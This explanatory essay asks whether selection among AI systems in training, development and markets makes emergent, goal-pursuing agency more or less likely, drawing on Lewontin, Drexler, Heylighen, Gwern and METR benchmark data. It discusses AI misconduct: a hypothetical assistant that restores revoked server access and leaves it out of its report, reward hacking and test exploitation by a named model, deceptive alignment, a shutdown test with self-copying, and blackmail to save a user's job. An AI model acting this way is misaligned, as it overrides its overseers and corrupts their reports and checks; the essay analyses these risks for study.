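# Whether selection among AI systems makes emergent agency likely or unlikely

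## What is being selected, and what would count as emergent agency?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems go through several rounds of selection, before and after release. Training strengthens whatever inside a system led to high scores, developers keep the versions that work, and customers pay for the products they find useful. Researchers disagree about what kind of system this produces. Some expect capable tools with no goals of their own. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2015 that a learned system that didn't do what people want would be unfit and would soon die out. Others expect agents, meaning systems that plan and act toward goals, perhaps including goals that nobody gave them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between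 militaries will favour AI agents that act selfishly. Broad agency might also emerge as a side effect of competence.

Selection is a process in which some variants last longer or leave more copies than others because of what they do. Fitness measures that success relative to rivals. For an AI system, it may mean reward during training, adoption by customers, or the number of copies running at one time. That number can be large. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

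### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a standard test for whether natural selection can operate in a population. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions:

1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

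Other writers word the conditions differently, but in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) finds the same three at the core of the usual summaries.

Lewontin stressed how little selection requires. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection can also act on things that aren't alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments on RNA in which a mutant molecule could resist an inhibiting chemical. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended entirely on the chemical.

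AI systems meet all three conditions, though not always in the way animals do. There is variation, since companies build different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. There is heredity when developers adjust an existing model to make the next version, or train a new model on an older one's outputs, which is called distillation. Hendrycks notes that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, because its makers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. On fitness, Lo and Zhao describe families of models that compete for computing power, capital and attention, with some ending up far more widely deployed than others.

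Boudry and Friederich call Lewontin's three conditions a minimal test, which a population can pass to a greater or lesser degree. In the textbook biological case, variation consists mostly of small accidental changes, and individuals inherit only from their parents. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow freely from rivals, so lines of descent mix. People also do much of the selecting. Breeding dogs for gentleness and breeding them for fighting both satisfy all three conditions, so meeting the conditions establishes only that some traits will spread among AI systems. Which traits spread depends on what raises fitness in a particular setting, and there are at least four settings to consider.

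### Four places where selection acts

| Place | What varies | Who or what selects | What carries over | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training selection | A model's attempts at a task, and the internal settings behind them | A score, applied automatically | Settings that make high-scoring behaviour likelier | Many adjustments within one training run |
| Developer selection | Models, instructions, data and training methods | Researchers and companies | Model files, outputs used for distillation, methods | Hours for an instruction, weeks or months for a model |
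| Market selection | Products and the ways customers set them up | Buyers and users | Running copies, and features that rivals imitate | Weeks to years |
| Uncontrolled selection | Systems that copy themselves with differences | No person; success depends on access to computers, money and other resources | The system's own files and instructions | Potentially minutes per generation |

The clearest case of training selection is reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more common. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the formal objective as usually being to maximise total reward over time. Suppose a company is training a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, to repair software. The model tries to fix the same bug twenty times, and five attempts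 pass the automatic checks. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in those five attempts more likely. The score depends on whether an attempt passed, so the model's reasons for making the attempt in that way affect the score only if they change the result.

Lewontin's language of parents and offspring fits training poorly, because training involves no rival individuals that live or die. Hendrycks uses a looser standard, under which heredity requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next, and training easily meets it. Whether training counts as selection matters little for the question of agency, because either way it changes which dispositions a model ends up with, according to the reward they produced.

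Developers then select among the results. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes engineers repeatedly varying and selecting whole models, user prompts, and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. People define the benchmarks and control the copying at each stage. But they judge mostly by outward behaviour, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn in *Reply to Boudry* that such testing has a limited chance of catching rare catastrophic failures. Buyers usually see less than developers do. A firm choosing between two coding assistants can compare price, speed and finished work, but has little information about how either model came to behave as it does.

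Selection is uncontrolled when no person decides which systems get copied and survive. Müller and colleagues call this the ecosystem scenario, in contrast to human-controlled breeding, while Boudry and Friederich speak of AI "going feral", like a domestic animal that regains control of its own reproduction. Self-copying alone would not be enough for this kind of selection. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case of natural selection. Müller and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems replicated themselves, but say this behaviour is not yet a consequence of evolution. There is also no agreed way to tell when a deployment has moved from breeding to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on this distinction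 until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

The four kinds of selection can favour different traits. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*, in which an abnormal particle spreads within a cell by suppressing the normal one, but kills any cell that has only abnormal particles left. Selection between particles therefore favours the abnormal type, while selection between organisms favours the normal one. Similarly, a coding assistant that learned to tamper with the checks on its work could score well in training but might lose its customers once they noticed. Evidence about one setting therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the others, and any claim that selection favours or removes agency needs to specify the setting.

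### Agency as a matter of degree

A classic textbook definition says that an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. That includes thermostats, so it is more useful to ask how much agency a system has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change, and in what kind of environment), goal complexity, and generality. Their autonomy scale runs from systems that can act only as their operator dictates to systems that perform every task without oversight. Their goal complexity scale starts with systems that have no goal, followed by systems that pursue a single goal directly. Higher levels include systems that break a hard goal into many subgoals and balance them against each other, and the highest level is a system that can generate its own goals without limit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025)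 also treats agency as graded, from systems that only react to their input to systems that can model what would have happened had they acted differently.

Five features bear most directly on selection: how well a system plans, how persistently it continues after setbacks, how long a task it can complete, how wide a range of goals it pursues, and how strongly it resists correction. A system can have some of these features without the others. For example, it might work for days on an elaborate plan and still stop as soon as its user tells it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest task length, measured by the effort a person would need, as a proxy for goal complexity. That is reasonable, but task length is a poor proxy for resistance to correction. The same underlying model can also have very different degrees of agency depending on the tools and access people give it.

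Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's survey includes two older definitions that differ on whose goals an agent pursues. Michael Wooldridge (1999) says agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives", while Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) say an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Most of the worry about AI agents concerns a shift from meeting design objectives to pursuing an agenda of their own. Three terms help to describe that shift.

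Bounded agency is planning and acting toward an assigned goal, within the limits of the task, and stopping when the task is done. It can be extensive. For example, a coding assistant asked to find out why a program crashes might read the code, test a guess, abandon it, try another, repair the fault after six hours and report back to the user.

Broad agency is pursuing goals beyond the assigned task, across situations or over time, including against correction. Suppose the same assistant, while repairing the crash, also gives itself permanent access to the company's servers. The user revokes the access, but in a later session, on an unrelated task, the assistant restores it and omits the change from its report. This recurrence across tasks, and after a correction, is evidence of broad agency. A single overstep, such as deleting the wrong folder, would be weak evidence, since bad judgement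 explains it just as well.

Emergent agency is broad agency that nobody specified or aimed to produce. The assistant's agency is emergent if the company wanted only a tool for repairing code, and the habit of securing access grew out of training that rewarded finished repairs. If the company had instead built the assistant to guard its own access whatever the consequences, its broad agency would be by design. An observer watching the assistant work could not tell these cases apart, because they differ only in their history. To call an incident emergent, investigators need to know what the developers trained for and what instructions the system had.

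All three terms describe how a system behaves and where that behavior comes from. They don't require consciousness or beliefs and desires like a person's, and neither does Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agency.

The assistant's interest in server access also illustrates instrumental convergence, a recurring idea in the literature. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. The thesis concerns how agents plan rather than how they evolved, so Boudry and Friederich treat it as separate from the claim that natural selection will make AI selfish.

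### What a filter does to a population

An example with illustrative numbers shows how selection can raise the share of broad agents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems have broad agency, and all 1,000 face the same test. If broad agents pass 60% of the time and the others 20% of the time, 60 broad agents and 180 others survive, which raises the broad agents' share from 10% to 25%. If developers then copy the survivors until there are 1,000 systems again and repeat the test, 150 of each kind pass, and the share reaches 50%.

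If broad agents pass only 15% of the time, perhaps because testers notice them overstepping and reject them, then 15 broad agents survive alongside 180 others. Their share falls to about 8% after one round.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If broad agents pass with probability *a* and the others with probability *b*, each round multiplies the odds of broad agency by *a*/*b*:

new odds = old odds × (*a*/*b*)

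In the favourable case the ratio is 3, and the odds of broad agency rise from 1:9 to 1:3 after one round of selection and to 1:1 after two. In the unfavourable case the ratio is 0.75, and one round lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:12. At that ratio, it would take about eight rounds to cut the odds tenfold. Lewontin does a similar calculation for pollen of the evening primrose *Oenothera*, where one gene gives pollen a 2.7-to-1 advantage in fertilisation and the inferior gene becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

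Domingos's remark that unfit systems die out is true in both versions of the example. In the favourable case, the first test eliminates 760 of the 1,000 candidates, including 40 of the 100 broad agents, yet the share of broad agents still rises. A stricter test would not necessarily lower that share. If it halved both pass rates, more systems would fail, but broad agents would make up the same share of the survivors. Knowing that failures are eliminated therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on whether broad agents fail more often than other systems.

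Broad agency could spread as a by-product trait, one that doesn't itself help a system to pass but goes together with a selected trait. Müller and colleagues raise a version of this possibility in their work on evolvable AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected for traits that left them in control of reproduction, whereas developers will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. The filter arithmetic is the same whether agency causes the higher pass rate or merely accompanies it, but the remedy would differ, since developers can stop rewarding a trait more easily than they can separate it from the competence they want.

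The calculation also assumes that 10% of candidates start with broad agency. Filtering can only increase the share of systems that already have it, so if no candidate had it at the start, no number of rounds would produce it. In real development, each round of training changes the systems as well as filtering them, so broad agency may appear at any stage, and the rate at which it appears matters as well as the pass rates.

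## Why might selection for useful work leave AI systems without goals of their own?

Several researchers expect broad agency to be rare among AI systems to begin with, and expect selection to make it rarer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisms had to survive and reproduce before evolution could favour anything else about them, so their other abilities grew up around self-preservation.
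2. People select AI systems for how well they perform tasks, and a system's own survival isn't part of the score.
3. When a system fails, wastes resources or does things nobody asked for, people stop using and copying it.
4. The systems that remain should therefore be competent and bounded, without goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The researcher Eric Drexler has developed the most detailed version of this argument, first in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and then in a series of essays. His claim is about what happens by default, and he accepts that people could build broad agents deliberately or that some ways of deploying AI might produce them by accident.

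### Where survival drives come from

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to try to dominate one another. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it" (quoted in Turing Post). They added that seeking dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

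AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, so the claim that AI doesn't evolve is too strong if taken literally. Drexler accepts that selection acts on AI and asks what it rewards. An animal has to stay alive continuously, change its own body as it grows and learns, and act on the world to find food. All of this is optional for software. A model can sit on a disk for a year and then run exactly as before, and its developers can improve it by installing a new version.

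Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the difference between living things and AI systems to metabolism. Living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. They constantly rebuild their own parts, and they die if the process stops. Evolution gave them internal stand-ins for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids the poison without any animal having to die. Many such mechanisms evolved over time, from pain to the ability to imagine future dangers, and together they give an animal preferences of its own. A language model is allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. It stops if its data centre loses power, but the centre's staff and equipment maintain the supply.

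This argument explains well why animals care about staying alive, but it shows only that one familiar cause of survival drives is missing from AI. Other causes could produce similar behaviour. The model in the power-cut example has no control over its electricity supply. An AI agent that manages a company's cloud-computing account has some control over whether the account stays open, and whether it would act to keep it open depends on its training and task.

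### What training and development reward

*The Resource Frame* (Drexler, revised January 2026) describes selection at several levels. Training keeps parameter settings that reduce errors on training tasks. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably yield useful systems, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. The selection criteria at these levels do not include a particular system's continued existence. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, which people select for being useful and pleasing.

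The surviving individual is also harder to identify in AI than in biology. An organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations, but even a poor intermediate version of a model helps determine the next adjustment in training. In what Drexler calls fleet learning, many running copies of a system pool their experience and receive the same update, so knowledge and skill carry over even if no single copy lasts.

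Drexler calls the usual result *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and has no standing aims in between. This is close to bounded agency but emphasizes who starts the activity. When a coding assistant is learning to fix bugs, a preference for still being in use next week would earn no extra reward, because it wouldn't change whether the repairs pass the checks.

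Reinforcement learning looks like a difficult case for this view, because it trains models to act over many steps for a score. Drexler replies that a reward is a signal for adjusting parameters, not something the model collects, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. His 2019 report cites work by the AI company DeepMind on agents that learned several Atari games. Researchers couldn't add the scores from different games as if they measured a single kind of value, and had to keep rescaling them to produce useful training signals. Drexler is right about how the algorithm works, but a model that aimed at high scores would also tend to get them, so the mechanics of the update can't rule such a model out.

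A trait can be present without earning any reward of its own. It may be a by-product, or it may come from the training data, which Drexler calls the *mimicry channel*. Language models learn from enormous amounts of writing by and about people who value their own survival, seek power and make long-term plans. The models pick up these patterns and can act on them when the context prompts them to. Drexler considers such patterns easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context.

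Selection for useful work rewards some persistence, at least indirectly. An agent that halts halfway through a six-hour repair fails the task, so training on long tasks strengthens whatever keeps the agent going to the end. Something similar happens after release. Drexler observed in 2019 that AI systems, like other software, are most likely to stay in use if they provide valuable services without disrupting their own operation. He called such tendencies *tropisms*, after the biological term for growth toward or away from a stimulus, and argued that they can arise across a whole economy without any single system planning for its own survival. Tropisms of this kind fall well short of broad agency.

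Drexler makes a stronger case against foundational drives than against emergent agency. He distinguishes the foundational drives of animals, which shape all their abilities, from what he calls *contingent agency*, which appears in particular systems because of how people trained, built or used them. He lists several possible causes, including reinforcement learning in an interactive environment, imitation of human behaviour, and designs that maintain goals over time. He thinks contingent agency is the easier problem because developers can change the training or the design. He may be right, but contingent agency can still be broad and emergent. A coding assistant that keeps restoring its revoked server access has broad agency, whether the habit comes from a deep drive or a pattern learned from novels.

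### Does optimisation remove everything else?

Drexler's 2019 report gives the fullest defence of the premise that people drop AI systems for wasteful or unrequested behaviour. Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, contrary to a common assumption. Just as optimising a vehicle for racing leaves no room for passengers, optimising an AI system for one task should strip out modelling, planning and searching that don't help with it, because they use up computing power.

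He attaches conditions. The objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score has to charge for both resources and unwanted effects. In simplified form:

score = value of the finished task − cost of resources − cost of unwanted effects

If the selection score accurately measures the quality of the result, resource use and side effects, a system loses points for taking extra permissions or running needless searches, and stronger optimisation removes more of this behaviour. If the score omits side effects, optimisation discourages only side effects that also use resources or spoil the result.

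Heylighen describes how an incomplete score can lead to reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that raises the score without achieving the purpose behind it. Similarly, scientists split their results into more and thinner papers when universities judge them by their number of publications. Heylighen argues that the more strongly a system optimises a single measure, the more likely it is to find and exploit such loopholes. Heylighen and Drexler reach different conclusions about stronger optimisation because they are describing different scores. It makes a system safer when the score includes the costs that matter, but can make it more dangerous when the score leaves them out.

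Pressure for efficiency hasn't kept AI systems' abilities narrow. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because off-task abilities use extra resources, but a single language model can now translate a letter, plan a journey and write software. Drexler also argues that broad knowledge needn't bring broad goals, since a translation system with a deep understanding of the world could use it only to translate better. This argument relies on the limits of the task rather than on efficiency leaving a system unable to do anything else.

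The effect of selection also depends on whether testers notice the unwanted behaviour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one system in ten has a habit of quietly keeping access it no longer needs, and that these systems otherwise perform as well as the rest. If testers catch the habit 2% of the time and reject the system whenever they do, the ratio of these systems' pass rate to that of the others is 0.98, and it takes about 114 rounds of selection to cut the odds of the habit tenfold. If testers never catch it, the ratio is 1 and the habit stays equally common. If testers catch it 2% of the time but the extra access makes a system 3% more likely to complete its tasks, the ratio becomes 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.01, and the habit slowly spreads even though testers reject every system they catch.

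Waste is easy to spot when it shows up in the bill, as it will if a system uses 20% more computing power than its rivals. A saved password probably won't show up there. The premise is therefore most convincing for behaviour that is expensive or spoils the result, and least convincing for behaviour that costs little, is hidden or helps with the task.

Selection by users adds a difficulty, because users reward what pleases them. Heylighen describes language models as selected to be submissive, even sycophantic, and cites reports of chatbots encouraging paranoid, psychotic or suicidal thinking. Drexler likewise expects the main danger to come from systems that evolve toward pleasing people, much as social media algorithms optimised for engagement have produced addiction and polarisation. Both treat this as a different problem from AI with goals of its own, but it also bears on the premise. Users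 may be more pleased by a system that glosses over its mistakes and oversteps than by one that reports them, in which case they would be selecting for concealment.

### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

Even a system built for useful work might have reasons to protect itself, if instrumental convergence applies to it. Drexler answers with another idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk often use it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a machine could equally have a small one, such as translating a single sentence. That task takes only moments, so acquiring more computers or resisting shutdown would be wasted effort. Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence covers agents whose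 final goals concern the future, and Drexler complains that many discussions drop this condition and apply it to anything intelligent.

A narrow goal can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. A limit on time and resources would prevent this. Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks have such limits, or could have them, since customers want results on time and at a reasonable cost. This is plausible for repairing a program or designing a part, but less so for "keep this website online" or "increase our sales", which have no natural end. A company that gives an AI agent this kind of task has to add the limits itself.

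In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposing view that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will recognise a need to survive. He had earlier concluded from a test of a chatbot that such systems "want to survive like we do". Researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email saying that the company no longer shared this aim and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot could copy itself to a new server. Because the researchers had supplied an unlimited goal, the test meets Drexler's condition and is weak evidence that training had instilled a wish to survive. It does show that a line of instructions is enough to supply the condition.

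Heylighen reaches much the same conclusion as Drexler but rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. He argues that an intelligent system can't list every possible action and score each one against a fixed goal. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to check. Language models avoid this search by choosing words that plausibly continue the text, and what counts as plausible reflects the values of the people who wrote the training data. Heylighen imagines asking a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model would propose machinery and materials but would never suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that step plausible.

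The calculation rules out exhaustive planning, but agents can manage without it. By Heylighen's own account, people compete for wealth, power and status without computing an overall optimum. They rely on rough cues that worked in the past, and an AI system could do the same if training had rewarded it for using such cues. Plausibility doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Heylighen expects most published text to reflect ethical norms, but the same text contains the ambition and rivalry that worry Drexler. Heylighen also suggests that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on additional training to prevent this.

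### Could bounded systems do all the work?

Much of Drexler's 2019 report argues that the most valuable work doesn't require broad agents, which would remove one reason people might still build them. He proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people and that together can do anything a single general AI agent could do. The collection includes services that develop new services. If a hospital needs a task done that no existing system can handle, these development services find out what the hospital wants, design and train a suitable system, test it, and upgrade it in use, so the system never has to improve itself.

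Agents are one kind of product in this scheme. A self-driving car is an agent, but it doesn't have to learn on its own from the roads it travels. The manufacturer can gather experience from thousands of cars, train an improved version centrally and test it before release. Drexler argues that this is faster and cheaper than having each car learn alone, and that it gives people a chance to catch errors.

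Drexler also disputes two arguments that general, self-directed agents are unavoidable. Some people expect AI that can improve AI to turn into such an agent almost automatically. He replies that many separate tools can already speed up research, and that developers with a system good enough to improve itself would find it more useful to apply it to ordinary development work. Others expect general agents to be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. He replies that people value what AI does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that services can provide all of it.

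Drexler's later essays apply the same approach to very large projects. Several models propose competing plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out limited parts of the work, and monitoring systems report problems. Human institutions already organise ambitious projects this way, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the example of spacecraft reaching the Moon without any one person understanding everything involved.

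In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that anyone who says capable AI must become dangerous bears the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show this for every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only some designs that avoid it. This is a fair answer to a claim of inevitability, but it doesn't show how likely emergent agency is. Bounded services could be feasible and still lose to a single agent if developers found the agent easier to build or customers found it more convenient. Drexler acknowledged in his 2019 report that so many people wanted to create artificial general intelligence that it would probably happen unless someone actively prevented it.

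### Risks that Drexler and Heylighen accept

Drexler accepts that selecting AI systems for usefulness leaves real risks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists reward hacking and deceptive alignment among these risks. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves as its trainers want while holding a different goal. Drexler regards both as problems for engineering and governance, not inevitable results of capability. He also accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would favour gathering resources and preserving itself, and might evade its constraints.

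These concessions weaken the argument more than he allows. In reward hacking, behaviour that nobody wanted gets the highest scores, so selection keeps behaviour that, according to the argument, it should remove. A deceptively aligned system has a goal of its own and survives selection because it performs well. Both could be rare, but the argument from usefulness can't show that they are, because in both cases the system looks useful to whoever is selecting.

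Drexler wrote in his 2019 report that the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour "must be a real concern", because evolution had already produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, including our own ancestors. He warned that linked services might together start to behave like an agent, and called for research into the conditions that would prevent this. He also worried about people deliberately giving AI open-ended goals. His example is a system with full internet access, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

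Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves with variation, because uncontrolled selection could favour those that spread fastest, whether or not they are useful. These agents might then compete with people for the electricity needed to run more copies, and could evolve values that conflict with human ones. He concludes that giving AI agents the ability to replicate is probably a bad idea.

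## Do developers and buyers favour agents over tools?

Developers and customers might pick agents even if, as Drexler argues, a collection of bounded services could do everything people want from AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could be a tool in the way Google Maps is. The software scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Karnofsky thought that in most software, programmers could separate calculating from acting and leave the acting to people.

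The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that tools of this kind would lose out to agents. Requiring people to approve every action slows a system down, so agents would be worth more to their owners. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from and how to use its computing power.

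### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when some of its steps speed up. If a person takes up a share *h* of the total time, then however fast everything else becomes,

greatest possible speed-up = 1/*h*

If human approval takes up half the time of a stock-trading decision, a better program can at most double the speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 90 minutes to repair a program and an engineer takes 10 minutes to approve the repair, a tenth of the total time. Once the AI needs one minute, approval takes up 91% of the time, and dropping it would make the process eleven times faster.

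A person working with an AI system can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern reports that from about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. Gwern adds that buyers never wanted advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and settles for a tool that only gives directions.

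Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument is convincing against requiring human approval, but weaker against limits set in advance. A trading firm can let a program place orders without approval and still restrict which shares it may trade and how much it may lose. Software can check such limits in a fraction of a second, so by Amdahl's law the firm would gain little speed by removing them.

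### What companies buy and build

Large companies have moved toward agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Use within any single business function is still low. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026), 12% of all 1,719 respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

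Eight in ten respondents told McKinsey that AI had made them personally more productive, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Buyers seem to choose agents largely for the value they expect and for how useful the agents feel to users. This is still market selection, but it is only weak evidence that agents do better work than the tools they replace.

Developers are trying to sell agents. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it promoted the model's results on multi-step assignments and its low cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that AI companies build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

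The companies also use their own agents heavily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical and the researchers help make the product, but their answers suggest that developers value agents for more than the revenue from selling them.

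### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

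chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds 50% of the time. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

Time horizons have grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that they had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days using a larger set of tasks, or 109 days using the older set. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra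 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is around 3.6 months.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a model with a week-long horizon may never have run unattended for a week.

The measurements are also uncertain, particularly for the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had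 evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, because they have to be self-contained and a computer has to be able to score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that few of the tasks penalise mistakes, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result.

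Figures from real work also suggest that agents are less capable than benchmarks indicate, though they are improving rapidly. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Agents at OpenAI therefore have an even chance of completing tasks of roughly two to four hours, compared with about a week on METR's tests. They are more reliable only on far shorter tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer.

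SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested agents on long assignments in eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design. The top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some of the scores, so the test measures refusals as well as ability.

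People still help agents complete long tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September figures had needed at least one human intervention. This looks like the middle period of advanced chess, when people still improved the result. The need for human help also varies by job. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

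Cost can favour people too. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model was better value than a person only on small budgets. Newer models may do better, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

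Lack of trust also slows the move to agents. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in May in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argued that a record time horizon wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Gwern was right that developers and buyers would move towards agents, but they have kept people involved for longer than one would expect from a simple reading of Amdahl's law, which accounts for the time reviewers add but not the mistakes they prevent.

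### Does acting make a system more capable?

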